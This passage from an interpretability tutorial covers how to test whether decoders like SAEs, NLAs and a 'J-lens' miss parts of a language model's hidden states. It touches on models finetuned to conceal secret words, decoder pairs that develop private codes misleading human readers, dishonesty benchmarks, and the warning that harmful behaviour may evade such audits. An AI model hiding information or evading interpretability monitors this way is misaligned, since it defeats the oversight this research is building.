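If 2 of 20 descriptions mention Spanish in both batches, the verbalizer is leaving the feature out. If the count drops from 18 to 2, the verbalizer was conveying it, and the next step is to check the reconstructions. If the reconstructions moved only 30% as far along the Spanish direction as the states did, the reconstructor lost most of the feature. The altered state may be unlike anything in the verbalizer's training data, so the researcher should check that the descriptions otherwise still make sense.

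*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), which describes a different kind of decoder, also checks the two directions separately. One test swaps the hidden state while keeping the candidate phrases fixed, to see whether their ranking changes. The other checks whether direction vectors built from text alone preserve a concept's identity.

Finetuned models provide a natural version of the removal test. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalizers trained on four original models to versions finetuned to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The three versions of each model were given the same text, but their descriptions differed and included the secret word at 14 to 27% of positions. Since only the hidden states had changed, the verbalizers must have been responding to them. At the remaining positions, the verbalizer may have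 left the word out, or the state may not have contained it.

Bazzani and Mossing added a component instead of removing one. They injected 58 concepts into Qwen3-8B at layer 12 and checked whether the descriptions mentioned them. Their baseline NLA named the concepts more reliably from layer 12 or 18 states than from layer 24 states, although it had trained only on layer 24. The verbalizer could evidently name these concepts, but the layers between injection and layer 24 may have weakened them or changed their form.

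A verbalizer may also leave something out because training doesn't reward reporting it, or because the verbalizer hasn't yet learned to. Bazzani and Mossing think both happen. For most of training, descriptions got steadily better at revealing secret words and injected concepts, so more training might recover what was still missing. More training wouldn't reverse the decline on maths problems, which came with extended training. Scores for whether a hint had misled the model, and for the age of a blog's author, stopped improving after the first 100 steps, perhaps because the hidden states hold little information about either. Finding the feature in h with a probe would rule out that explanation, but failure to find it wouldn't be confirmation.

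Another approach is to show the verbalizer the component by itself. Blasi Núñez and colleagues took the hidden state of a model finetuned with a secret word, subtracted the original model's hidden state, and had an NLA describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the finetuned models. If a verbalizer can name a component alone but omits it when describing the full state, it is using the space in the description for other content.

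The simplest test of the reconstructor is to reword a description without changing what it claims. Denamganaï had another language model do this. The median rewording moved the reconstruction by 2% of the angle between it and the reconstruction for an unrelated conversation. But 5% of rewordings moved it by more than 25%, even though a judge had found their meaning unchanged. If the original text was adequate, so was the reworded one, and the extra error came from the reconstructor. Reading the rewordings didn't reveal which ones would cause these large shifts.

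The opposite test changes a claim in the description and checks whether the reconstruction changes to match. In Denamganaï's experiments, changing a single token, such as "trademark" to "copyright", moved the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees on average, compared with its usual error of 22 degrees. This may be too little, but to tell, we would need to know how far the model's own hidden state moves when the conversation is about copyright instead.

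Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from descriptions. On average, removing a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than removing a false one, so the reconstructor makes some use of true claims. The pattern was too noisy to tell whether an individual claim was true. A deletion that leaves the error unchanged is also ambiguous, because the reconstructor may not use the claim or may get the same information from another sentence.

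All of these tests need a judge other than the reconstructor to decide whether the text is adequate. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) trained verbalizers and reconstructors together in an artificial setting where the researchers knew the exact truth. The pairs consistently developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false statements. A component of the hidden state can therefore be reconstructed from the text, and so be absent from the leftover, even though the text misinforms a person who reads it.

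## Testing whether the model ignores the leftover

To find out whether a model uses what a decoder missed, a researcher can take the leftover out during a run and check whether the output changes. The basic removal test has four steps:

1. Run the model on a set of texts and record its next-token probabilities, p, at every position.
2. At the chosen layer, use the decoder to split each hidden state h into r and e.
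3. Run the model again on the same texts, but replace e with something that carries no information about the text it came from.
4. Record the new probabilities, q, and measure how far they are from p.

There are three usual replacements. The researcher can set the leftover to zero, so that the later layers receive r instead of h. She can use the leftover's mean over many texts, ē, so that they receive r + ē. Or she can take the leftover e′ from an unrelated text, so that they receive r + e′. (Swapping leftovers between carefully matched runs is a different test, which looks for a particular piece of the computation.)

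These replacements move the state by different amounts. If v is the variance of the leftover around its mean, the mean squared distances are

setting to zero: ‖ē‖² + v

using the mean: v

using another text's leftover: 2v

Suppose the leftover is a single number that is equally likely to be 2 or 4. Setting it to zero gives a mean squared change of 10, compared with 1 for replacing it with its mean and 2 for replacing it with another text's leftover. Of the 10, 9 comes from removing the mean, 3, which is the same for every text. Later layers may need that constant, so removing it may change the output a lot. If adding ē to r restores the output, the decoder left out something the model needs, but it is the same for every text.

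The researcher also has to decide whether to replace the leftover at one position or at all of them. If only one is replaced, the test can miss information that attention blocks can fetch from other positions. Replacing every leftover prevents this, but small errors at many positions may then add up.

### Measuring the change

The standard measure for step 4 is the KL divergence, averaged over positions:

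KL = Σ p · ln(p/q), summed over the vocabulary

Researchers often report the change in loss instead. The loss is −ln of the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next, so it doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the other tokens. Suppose the intact model gives 50% to the correct token, 49% to a second token and 1% to a third. After the removal, it still gives 50% to the correct token, but 1% to the second and 49% to the third. The loss is the same, but the KL divergence is 1.87 nats.

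The loss can improve even as the model's behaviour moves further from the original. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes an SAE whose reconstructions lowered the loss by shifting probability towards the correct next token, but whose KL divergence was more than four times that of a standard TopK SAE. The paper interprets this as sharper predictions rather than damage, but in either case the change affected the model's output.

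Averaging over tokens can also hide changes, because a rise in loss of 0.4 on one token cancels a fall of 0.4 on another. *Copy Suppression* (2023) tested an explanation of one attention head in GPT-2 Small by keeping only the behaviour that the explanation covered. This recovered 82% of the head's effect when measured by the net change in loss, but only 45% when measured by the average absolute change. KL divergence is never negative, so its values can't cancel across tokens.

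Task scores are even coarser, because they can barely move when the outputs change noticeably. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) replaced one hidden state with its SAE reconstruction on 500 test examples. The task score changed by at most 0.014, while agreement between the outputs before and after the replacement ranged from 0.873 to 0.975, depending on the condition.

### Loss recovered

Many SAE papers summarise the removal test with a score called loss recovered. It compares the loss with the reconstruction to the loss with the whole state set to zero. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines it as

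loss recovered = 1 − (L_r − L_intact) / (L_zero − L_intact)

A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and an SAE that always outputs zero scores 0%. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of SAE evaluations, defines the score the same way.

Suppose the loss is 2.0 with the model intact, 12.0 with the layer zeroed and 2.3 with the reconstruction. The score is 1 − 0.3/10, or 97%, even though an increase of 0.3 nats means the model gives the correct tokens 26% less probability on a geometric average. The score is high only because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much. A loss of 12 is slightly worse than guessing at random from a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens.

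A loss increase of 0.3 nats is hard to interpret, so Gao and colleagues converted losses into equivalent pretraining compute. Their 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zeroing the layer. But replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions raised GPT-4's loss to what they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

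Loss recovered can also rank decoders in the wrong order when they come from different parts of a model, as *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) points out. Zeroing the output of one attention layer raises the loss far less than zeroing the residual stream. Suppose zeroing the layer's output raises the loss from 2.0 to 2.5, and replacing it with an SAE's reconstruction raises the loss to 2.1. The SAE scores 80%, well below the 97% in the example above, even though it adds only a third as much loss.

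A more demanding baseline replaces the state with its mean instead of zero. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses this baseline, and so does *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which argues that zeroing the residual stream pushes the network into states it doesn't normally reach. If replacing the state with its mean gives a loss of 7.0 in our example, the score falls from 97% to 94%. Using KL divergence instead of loss doesn't help if the denominator still comes from a zeroed layer, as it does in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026).

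All of these scores measure how much better the reconstruction is than a bad substitute. Judging whether the model ignores the leftover requires the raw change, which is 0.3 nats regardless of the baseline.

### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

The raw change in output is hard to interpret without knowing how much a random change of the same size to the state would move the output. In 2024, Wes Gurnee made this comparison on GPT-2 Small, using about two million tokens of text. He replaced each state with its SAE reconstruction and, separately, with a random point at the same distance from the original. In the residual stream, the reconstruction changed the output 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did, depending on the layer, as measured by KL divergence. Changing only the length of the states had almost no effect, so the difference wasn't caused by reconstructions usually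 being a little too short.

This result was worrying because if SAE errors were only noise, they should have done about as much harm as other noise of the same size. The gap suggested that SAEs were systematically leaving out or distorting something the model relies on.

Gurnee suggested that his random points might be a poor comparison, because the model may hardly respond to changes along directions in which its hidden states don't vary. GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions. If nearly all the variation were in 100 of them, a change in a random direction would put only 13% of its squared length in those 100, but an SAE error might put nearly all of it there.

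Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, found that uniformly random directions had much less effect on the output than random directions whose mean and covariance matched those of real states. They also found that moving a state towards another real state changed the output sooner than moving it towards a matched random one. They didn't test SAE errors.

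Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in that second comparison. The direction from a state x towards another state y is y − x, so moving along it also removes some of x. They instead used y − z, the difference between two unrelated states, which changes x without specifically erasing it. With this correction, real and matched random directions had nearly the same effect. Heimersheim has since added a note to the earlier post saying he is less confident in its results on directions.

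Lee and Heimersheim then reran Gurnee's comparison and confirmed that SAE reconstructions change the output far more than uniformly random points at the same distance. Perturbations in the more realistic directions gave an average KL divergence that was generally much closer to the SAE's, and nearly the same at layer 6. But the match varied considerably between layers, which they don't explain. Engels and colleagues later summarised these results as showing that the effect disappears with the better baseline, which is a little stronger than what Lee and Heimersheim reported.

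So SAE errors in GPT-2 Small are probably not unusually harmful for their size, at least in some layers. They can still affect the output substantially, since realistic perturbations of the same size do too. A researcher who adds uniformly random noise of the leftover's size and sees little change therefore can't conclude that removing the leftover would be just as safe.

### Effects that appear only above a certain size

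Heimersheim and Mendel's other finding complicates the removal test. When they turned a state in an early layer of GPT-2 Small towards a random direction, the output barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, and then it changed quickly. They call the flat region a plateau. This may be because the model corrects small errors, which it would need to do if its features overlap and interfere with one another.

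Lee and Heimersheim saw a similar pattern when they moved states along the SAE's error direction. The output typically stayed nearly constant at first and then changed more steadily. A small part of a leftover may therefore look harmless when removed alone.

A model can ignore each of two components of the leftover but still respond to the pair. Suppose the output changes if and only if the state moves by more than 5, and the leftover consists of two perpendicular components of length 4. Removing either one moves the state by 4, so the output stays the same. Removing both moves it by about 5.7, so the output changes. A researcher who tests a leftover piece by piece should therefore also test the whole.

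The removal test can also overstate how much the model uses the leftover's content, because a reconstruction may disturb the model simply by not resembling a real hidden state. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial states from SAE features and found that they lacked the plateaus that surround real states, even when the features had realistic statistics. Some of the change after replacing h with r could come from this lack of resemblance.

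### Directions that change only the model's confidence

A quick way to check whether a leftover matters is to multiply it by the unembedding matrix and see which tokens it favours. But a leftover that favours none can still affect the token scores through the final normalisation, which divides the state by a measure of its length before the model computes those scores.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied last-layer neurons that have large output weights but almost no direct effect on token scores. They found that these neurons write almost entirely into the unembedding matrix's effective null space, the directions that the matrix nearly deletes. In GPT-2 Small, this space consists of about the last dozen of 768 directions. Anything written there lengthens the state, so the normalisation shrinks every score and the model becomes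 less confident. The researchers call these entropy neurons, after the usual measure of how spread out the probabilities are.

Suppose there are only two possible tokens. Without the neuron, the final state has length 3 and the tokens' scores are 4 and 2, so the top token has a probability of 88%. The neuron adds a perpendicular component of length 4 in the null space, which increases the state's length to 5. Normalisation now multiplies both scores by three fifths, giving 2.4 and 1.2, so the top token's probability falls to 77%.

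Removing this component leaves the top token unchanged, so a test that compares only the model's top choices misses the effect. Multiplying the component by the unembedding matrix misses it too, because the component's direct contribution to both scores is zero. The removal does change the output distribution, with a KL divergence of about 0.05 nats.

To measure this indirect route, Stolfo and colleagues set each neuron to its average value over 25,600 tokens of web text and recorded how much the loss changed. They then repeated the test with the normalisation's scaling factor held at its original value. The two results differed substantially for six entropy neurons, but not significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For some of the entropy neurons, only a small fraction of the effect remained when the factor was fixed. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in several model families,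 in models with up to 7 billion parameters. The SAE features that Sun and colleagues linked to Gemma's confidence seem to work the same way.

These directions can also matter through their effect on attention. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) examined the 5% of directions in Llama 2 13B with the least effect on token scores. Removing them from the residual stream after an early layer raised the loss sharply. Cancedda traced this to attention sinks. An attention head's weights must add up to one, so when a head has no useful information to copy, it puts most of its weight on the first token. The model marks that token with a very long vector, which lies almost entirely in these directions. Without the mark, heads copy in information that they would otherwise leave out.

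In a different removal test, Cancedda swapped the same part of each state with the corresponding part from another text, taken at the same position, and the sharp effect disappeared. In Llama 2, every text begins with the same special token, and the model can't look ahead, so the first state is identical in every text and swapping it changes nothing. Replacing the first token's leftover with its average at that position would also change nothing. Swaps and position-by-position averages therefore don't test the first token.

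Cancedda found that he could remove another quarter of the directions after layer 12 as long as he kept the ones that mark the first token. The loss rose from 2.47 to 2.74, which he counts as low. But this increase of 0.27 nats is nearly as large as the one in the loss-recovered example, so it would be wrong to say that the model ignores those directions.

### Later layers can compensate

The output may also stay nearly the same because a later part of the model compensates for the removal. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they removed one attention layer, another often compensated.

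Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. They compared how much a head directly adds to the correct token's score with how much that score fell when they replaced the head's output with its output on an unrelated text. If the head adds 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed this self-repair. It was usually partial and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it overcorrected, and the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda attributed perhaps 30% of it to the final normalisation and concluded that a single simple explanation is unlikely.

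Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that there is one after all. In their experiments, four models judged whether statements were true or false, and every true statement had a false twin that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two neurons supplied a little over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers set the signal in these neurons to various strengths λ, from 1 (its normal value) through 0 (halfway to the twin's value) to −1 (the twin's value). For each strength, they measured how much other components contributed to the verdict. The contribution was close to a straight line:

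contribution = a + γλ

Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and for 52 of them it was negative. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 counterweights because they counteract the signal even in the intact model. Removing the signal also removes this counteraction, which looks like a repair even though no new mechanism has switched on.

Suppose a component adds 2.0 to an answer's score, and a later layer reads that component and subtracts 1.5 in response. Removing the component also removes the response, so the score falls by only 0.5. If the researcher holds the later layer's output at its original value during the removal, the score falls by 2.0. If a drop of 0.5 is within the tolerance, the researcher can say that the model ignores the component on those inputs, but not that later layers don't read it. On other inputs, the two effects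 may not cancel as closely.

It isn't clear how far this account extends. Ahmad and colleagues chose components that favour or suppress words for truth and falsity, and tested them on a single kind of task, apart from a check on GPT-2 Small. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate for ordinary text. All of these studies removed parts of the model, such as heads and neurons, rather than a decoder's leftovers. Later layers would presumably react the same way to the removal of a leftover that contains such a component's output, but that needs testing.

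It helps to test the leftover at several strengths, for example by passing r + te to the later layers with t = 0.5, 0 and −1. If the output stays the same at t = 0 but changes at the other values, the result at zero was a coincidence.

The decoder itself can also compensate for the missing part. End-to-end SAEs, for example, are trained to preserve the model's output instead of the hidden state. Lee and Heimersheim note that these SAEs generally have a large reconstruction error but a low KL divergence, so a removal test would suggest that the model ignores most of what they leave out. But the model may be reaching the same output by a different path through its later layers. Comparing the hidden states in those layers, as well as the final probabilities, can reveal this.

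### Effects on later tokens

Removing a leftover at one position can also affect tokens well beyond the next one. Gurnee changed the state at a single position and tracked the predictions for the next 16 tokens. The SAE reconstruction generally kept shifting them more than a uniformly random change of the same size.

To cover a whole reply, the researcher can let the intact model write it, then compute both models' next-token probabilities at every token of that fixed text. The sum of the KL divergences across a reply, averaged over many such replies, equals the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over complete replies. Even an average of 0.002 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over 500 tokens, which means the altered model gives the original replies only 37% as much probability, on a geometric average.

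### Rare use

A model may need a component only once in a while. If removing it changes the prediction by 5 nats on one token in 10,000 and has no effect elsewhere, it adds

5 / 10,000 = 0.0005 nats

to the mean, which would pass any reasonable tolerance.

Components of this kind may be common. Rushing and Nanda found that attention heads have a significant direct effect on only a small share of tokens, so they measured self-repair on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. The researcher can likewise test the leftover separately on texts where it is unusually large, or on the situations that matter most to the audit.

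A separate tolerance for each token helps only if the sample contains one of the rare cases. If one token in 10,000 is such a case, a sample of 10,000 independent tokens has a 37% chance of containing none. Sampling about 30,000 lowers that chance to 5%. Tokens from the same text aren't independent, so the number needed may be much higher.

### Reporting an upper limit

A finite test can put an upper limit on the effect of removing a leftover for a stated kind of input, but it can't show that the effect is exactly zero. Suppose a researcher draws 1,000 customer-service chats at random and replaces the leftover at layer 24 with its mean. The total change over a full reply averages 0.12 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.30 between chats. The standard error is 0.30/√1,000, or about 0.0095, so the one-sided 95% upper limit on the average is 0.12 + 1.645 × 0.0095 ≈ 0.136 nats.

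This limit depends on the sample being representative of the rare, large effects, and it may not be. If one reply in 2,000 changes by 50 nats, those replies add 0.025 to the true average, bringing it to 0.145. The sample has a 61% chance of containing none of them.

She can also report an upper limit on how common large changes are, which doesn't need this assumption. Suppose none of the 1,000 replies in the sample changed by more than 2 nats. If the true share of replies that change by that much is f, the chance of finding none in the sample is (1 − f)^1,000, which falls to 5% at f = 0.003. So she can write, "In chats like these, replacing the leftover at layer 24 with its mean changes fewer than 0.3% of replies by more than 2 nats, with 95% confidence." If the company handles a million such chats a month, nearly 3,000 replies could still have large changes. She would need a new sample before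 making the same claim about chats in another language.

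## Testing whether the leftover carries part of the computation

If removing the leftover changes a model's output, this doesn't show whether later layers used a fact in the leftover or only handled an unnatural state badly. A sharper test is to replace the leftover with one that has different content and check whether the answer changes to match the new content.

### Swapping leftovers between two runs

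Take the prompt "Anna lives in Paris, so her country is" and a second prompt with "Rome" in place of "Paris". Call the two runs A and B. At the chosen layer and position, the decoder splits both hidden states:

h_A = r_A + e_A

h_B = r_B + e_B

The researcher then reruns prompt A with r_A + e_B as the state. The reconstruction still comes from the Paris prompt, and only the leftover comes from the Rome prompt. If the model now answers "Italy", this suggests the leftover carried the city, or something the model had worked out from it. Simply damaging the state would make "France" less likely, but it wouldn't favour "Italy" over "Spain".

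Let m, the score of "Italy" minus the score of "France", measure the effect. Suppose m is −4 in run A and rises to 4 when the researcher replaces the whole state with h_B. If swapping only the leftover raises m to −1, the leftover produces 3/8 of the full effect. If the two parts act independently, the opposite swap, r_B + e_A, should produce the other 5/8. If it produces only 2/8, later layers respond more strongly when both parts come from the same run.

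The whole-state swap is a better comparison than run B itself because it changes only one position, and later attention blocks may still copy "Paris" from another position. If even this swap has no effect, the researcher has picked a position or layer that doesn't matter for the answer.

A probe on the leftover can be misleading when a decoder merely shrinks a feature, but the swap avoids this problem. Let s be 1 for Paris and −1 for Rome. If the decoder outputs 0.8s, replacing the Paris leftover with the Rome leftover changes the state's value only from 1 to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the answer will probably stay the same. If the decoder omits s, the swap changes the value to −1. If the decoder outputs 1.5s, the swap changes the value to 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, which pushes the answer further towards "France".

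After a successful swap, the researcher can find how the leftover reached the output by repeating the swap with another component clamped, meaning held at its run A value in every later layer. Suppose the leftover contains a value d, a later layer copies d into a readable direction c, and the answer depends on 2c + 0.5d. The swap changes d from −1 to 1, so the total moves from −2.5 to 2.5. With c clamped at −1, the total reaches only −1.5, so a fifth of the effect bypasses c and the rest passes through it. Even if clamping c had cancelled the whole effect, d would still be part of the computation, because the model computes c from it.

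### Splitting concepts at the edge of the J-space

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports experiments with both the swap and the clamp. The researchers used average vectors for concepts instead of leftovers from a single pair of prompts. For each concept, they recorded Claude Sonnet 4.5's state just before it replied to "Tell me about" that concept, then subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. The J-space part of these vectors holds only 6–7% of the variance.

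The first experiment was the naming task described earlier, run on fourteen categories. The new item was always outside the model's ten most likely answers before the swap, and the swap succeeded if the item reached the top five.

A second experiment used questions with an unspoken step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out "spider" first. For each unspoken step, the researchers averaged the hidden states from prompts that imply it through different clues, then subtracted the average over all the unspoken steps. The J-space part, built from 25 token directions instead of 16, typically held 10–15% of the variance. Here a swap counted as successful only if the model's first choice became the matching answer, such as 6 when "ant" replaced "spider".

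| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Question with a hidden step |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens token directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space clamped | 0% | 6% |

The clamp held the J-lens coordinates for the relevant concept at their original values. In the naming task, the remainder had little effect, and the clamp removed that effect entirely. In the second task, swapping the remainder redirected more than a quarter of the answers, so the remainder carries usable information about the hidden step. Most of that effect passes through the J-space, presumably because later layers detect the concept in the remainder and write it into the J-space. With the clamp on, the swap still redirected the answer in about five of 90 trials (6%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 12%), so a small part of the effect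 may bypass the J-space.

The 59% and 5% come from changes of equal size, although the two parts normally differ in size. A part with 6.5% of the variance is about a quarter as long as the whole vector, and the remainder is nearly four times as long as that part. The comparison therefore measures each part's effect per unit of length, and may understate the remainder's effect at its normal size.

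Another experiment partly addresses this concern. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in it, injected a concept into the user's message, and asked what it noticed. Injecting the J-space part led to a correct report nearly as often as injecting the pure J-lens direction. Injecting the remainder produced few reports even at several times the strength, and almost none under the clamp.

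Disabling attention heads helps show how such an effect travels between positions. The J-space study identified the 1% of middle-layer heads that best copy J-lens directions and set their outputs to zero. The model's rate of reporting injected concepts fell from 54% to 9%, while disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers didn't lower it. Ordinary prediction changed much less. The top token differed at 5% of positions, compared with 2% when the random heads were disabled.

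Some content is in the remainder only because its name, such as "Tchaikovsky", takes more than one token. The researchers built extra directions for such words by averaging the states just before the word would appear and correcting for how the states normally vary. When asked the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answers "Russian". Swapping the new "Tchaikovsky" direction for the "Beethoven" one changes the answer to "German", but swapping the J-lens directions for the first token of each name doesn't. The J-lens therefore misses some content that the model uses and that a larger dictionary could include.

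### What survives when the J-space is suppressed

The opposite experiment suppresses the readable part and leaves the rest of the state in place. At each position, across a band of layers, the researchers removed the state's projection onto the ten most active J-lens directions. They spared the ten tokens that the intact model was most likely to output next, so that the test would affect reasoning more than word choice. Light, medium and heavy versions covered different bands of layers.

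The model stayed fluent and could still parse text. Even heavy suppression had almost no effect on how well it answered multiple-choice knowledge questions, found answers in a passage, classified sentiment or judged whether a sentence was grammatical. But its scores on analogies, summaries, translation, sonnets and decoding a simple cipher fell well below those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Its accuracy on questions with a hidden step dropped to nearly zero under heavy suppression. Its performance on maths problems held up much better when it could write out its working. The researchers attribute this to the written working holding the intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise hold.

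It is unclear how much of the surviving ability depends on the remainder, because the experiment removed only ten of the about 25 J-lens directions typically active in a state, and only in some layers.

Tests on single facts give clearer evidence that the model uses what the J-lens leaves out. In one, the model continued a passage with lines of about equal width, which requires tracking the length of each line. It broke the lines in roughly the right place, but no number appeared near the top of the J-lens readout. Changing any count in the forties to one in the sixties along the J-lens directions didn't move the line break, so the model must have used a record of the length that the J-lens missed. When the researchers asked for the length instead, numbers appeared in the readout, and the same change shifted the answer from 46 to 65. Across eleven passages, this change reliably shifted the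 answers but not the line breaks.

In another test, "Spanish" did appear in the J-lens readout while the model read a Spanish passage. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer about the passage's language, and changed the famous author it named in that language from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. A decoder can therefore name a fact correctly while the model uses another copy of that fact to perform a task.

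Whether the model uses a component can also depend on the task. In 63 test items, a sentence hinted at something such as France, and the model had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the J-lens direction for "France" in the early layers of the J-space's range barely affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid it. A researcher who tested only naming would have concluded that the model doesn't use this direction in those layers.

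The same study trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on ethical principles, then measured its dishonesty in situations where nobody asked it to reflect. On one benchmark, which tests whether the model admits to having invented a software bug, the training lowered the dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 J-lens directions for words about ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, so these directions carried most of the improvement.

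On a second benchmark, which tests whether a model follows hidden instructions to deceive a user, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing 63 such directions raised the trained model's score to 0.23, but it also raised the untrained model's score to 0.48. The gap between the models shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25, so about three quarters of the improvement didn't depend on the chosen directions. That part may depend on other words in the J-space or on something outside it.

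Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the work. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache developed a theory of consciousness in which many specialised processes share information through a "global workspace". In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) interpret the language experiment as consistent with this theory, because the swap affected flexible tasks but not routine ones. They also point out that the J-space's directions run through the same units that carry everything else, so a researcher can't isolate the remainder by switching units off. In another commentary in the collection, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports independently replicating some of the findings on an open-weight model.

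The J-space researchers warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space, as the line breaks did. So an auditor who finds nothing alarming in the J-lens readout can't rule out such behaviour.

### Error nodes in circuits

Some researchers describe a behaviour as a circuit, a graph of the model's components and how they influence one another. If the components are SAE features, the graph omits whatever the SAEs failed to reconstruct. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) therefore gave each SAE an error node whose value is the leftover e.

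They scored error nodes in the same way as features, by the effect of patching in the value from a contrasting prompt. Running the model separately for every node would be too expensive, so the method estimates the effect with a gradient, in the simplest case

effect ≈ (e_B − e_A) · ∇m

where ∇m is the gradient of the answer score with respect to the state in run A. This is the leftover swap from the Paris example, except that it assumes the output changes in proportion to the state.

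One task used sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb must agree with "girls", not the nearer "assistants". In Gemma 2 2B, some of the error nodes with the largest effects are at the last word, where the model has to predict the verb. Removing the residual stream's error nodes did far more damage than removing those of the attention and MLP layers.

The usual score for such a circuit is faithfulness:

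F = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

Here m(circuit) is the answer score after replacing every node outside the circuit with its average, and m(empty) is the score after replacing every node. A perfect circuit has F = 1. F becomes unstable when the intact model scores only slightly higher than the empty circuit. For example, if m is 0.6 for the model, 0.5 for the empty circuit and 1.0 for the circuit, F is 5.

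Sentences on which the model is not confident can greatly affect a circuit's average faithfulness. In a replication on Gemma 2 2B, a circuit of about 1,000 nodes had a mean faithfulness of 0.83. The mean fell to 0.53 when the test included only the 16,433 of 50,538 sentences on which the model was confident. The circuit worked well on about half of those sentences and failed almost completely on the rest.

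The damage from removing residual error nodes also builds up across layers. If each layer's reconstruction kept 90% of the relevant signal and the losses multiplied, only about 6% would remain after 26 layers. Poor performance after removing all the error nodes therefore doesn't show that the leftover at any single layer carries much of the computation.

The split by Engels and colleagues into linear and nonlinear error suggests another objection when restoring the error nodes also restores the right verb. If only the nonlinear part is needed, the SAE may have created most of it, and restoring it may help simply by turning an unnatural reconstruction back into a normal state. If the linear part is needed, the SAE may have missed real features. These might be small and spread over several dimensions, so an SAE would need several dictionary entries to capture them, with little gain in accuracy.

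The swap is some evidence against the first explanation. Patching in error nodes from the contrasting sentence raised the score of that sentence's verb, and making a state more natural shouldn't favour one verb over the other. But both explanations could be partly right. A researcher could separate them by restoring the linear and nonlinear parts one at a time, then swapping each between sentences.

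In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the model's MLP layers with a learned dictionary of features, and their attribution graphs also include error nodes for whatever the dictionary missed. These nodes have no inputs, so the graph shows what a leftover influences but not what produced it.

Two scores measure how much the graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of each node's inputs that comes from features or input tokens, averaged across nodes and weighted by their importance. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the input to the output without passing through an error node. The replacement score is usually lower because a route counts only if it avoids error nodes at every step. For example, if 90% of the influence at each of three steps comes from features or tokens, about 73% avoids error nodes at all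 three.

The J-space study built similar graphs with J-lens directions as the named nodes. Most of the influence on the output passed through remainder nodes, a larger share than in graphs built from learned dictionaries. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the graph contained nodes for 21, 42, 49 and "doubled". Swapping "doubled" for "tripled" changed Sonnet 4.5's answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. Replacing 42 with 63 also gave 70 (63 + 7), and replacing 21 with 63 gave 133 (63 × 2 + 7), so later layers were calculating with these values.

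The first addition left no such trace. Swapping the J-lens directions for 4 or 17 had essentially no effect, and 21 appeared in the graph already computed. The researchers conclude that this addition takes place outside the J-space. Dehaene and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it had added them. They suggest that the J-space similarly misses some of the computation, but say that the evidence is still limited.

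### Changing the reconstruction and keeping the leftover

The opposite swap changes what the decoder reports and keeps the leftover. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's description suggested that the model was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the description, then reconstructed one state from the original description and another from the edited one.

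Adding the difference between the two reconstructions to the original state gives

h + (r_edited − r) = r_edited + e

so the leftover stays in place. The researchers also rescaled the difference to various strengths, because they wanted to steer the model and not only to test the leftover. With enough strength, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers. But steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

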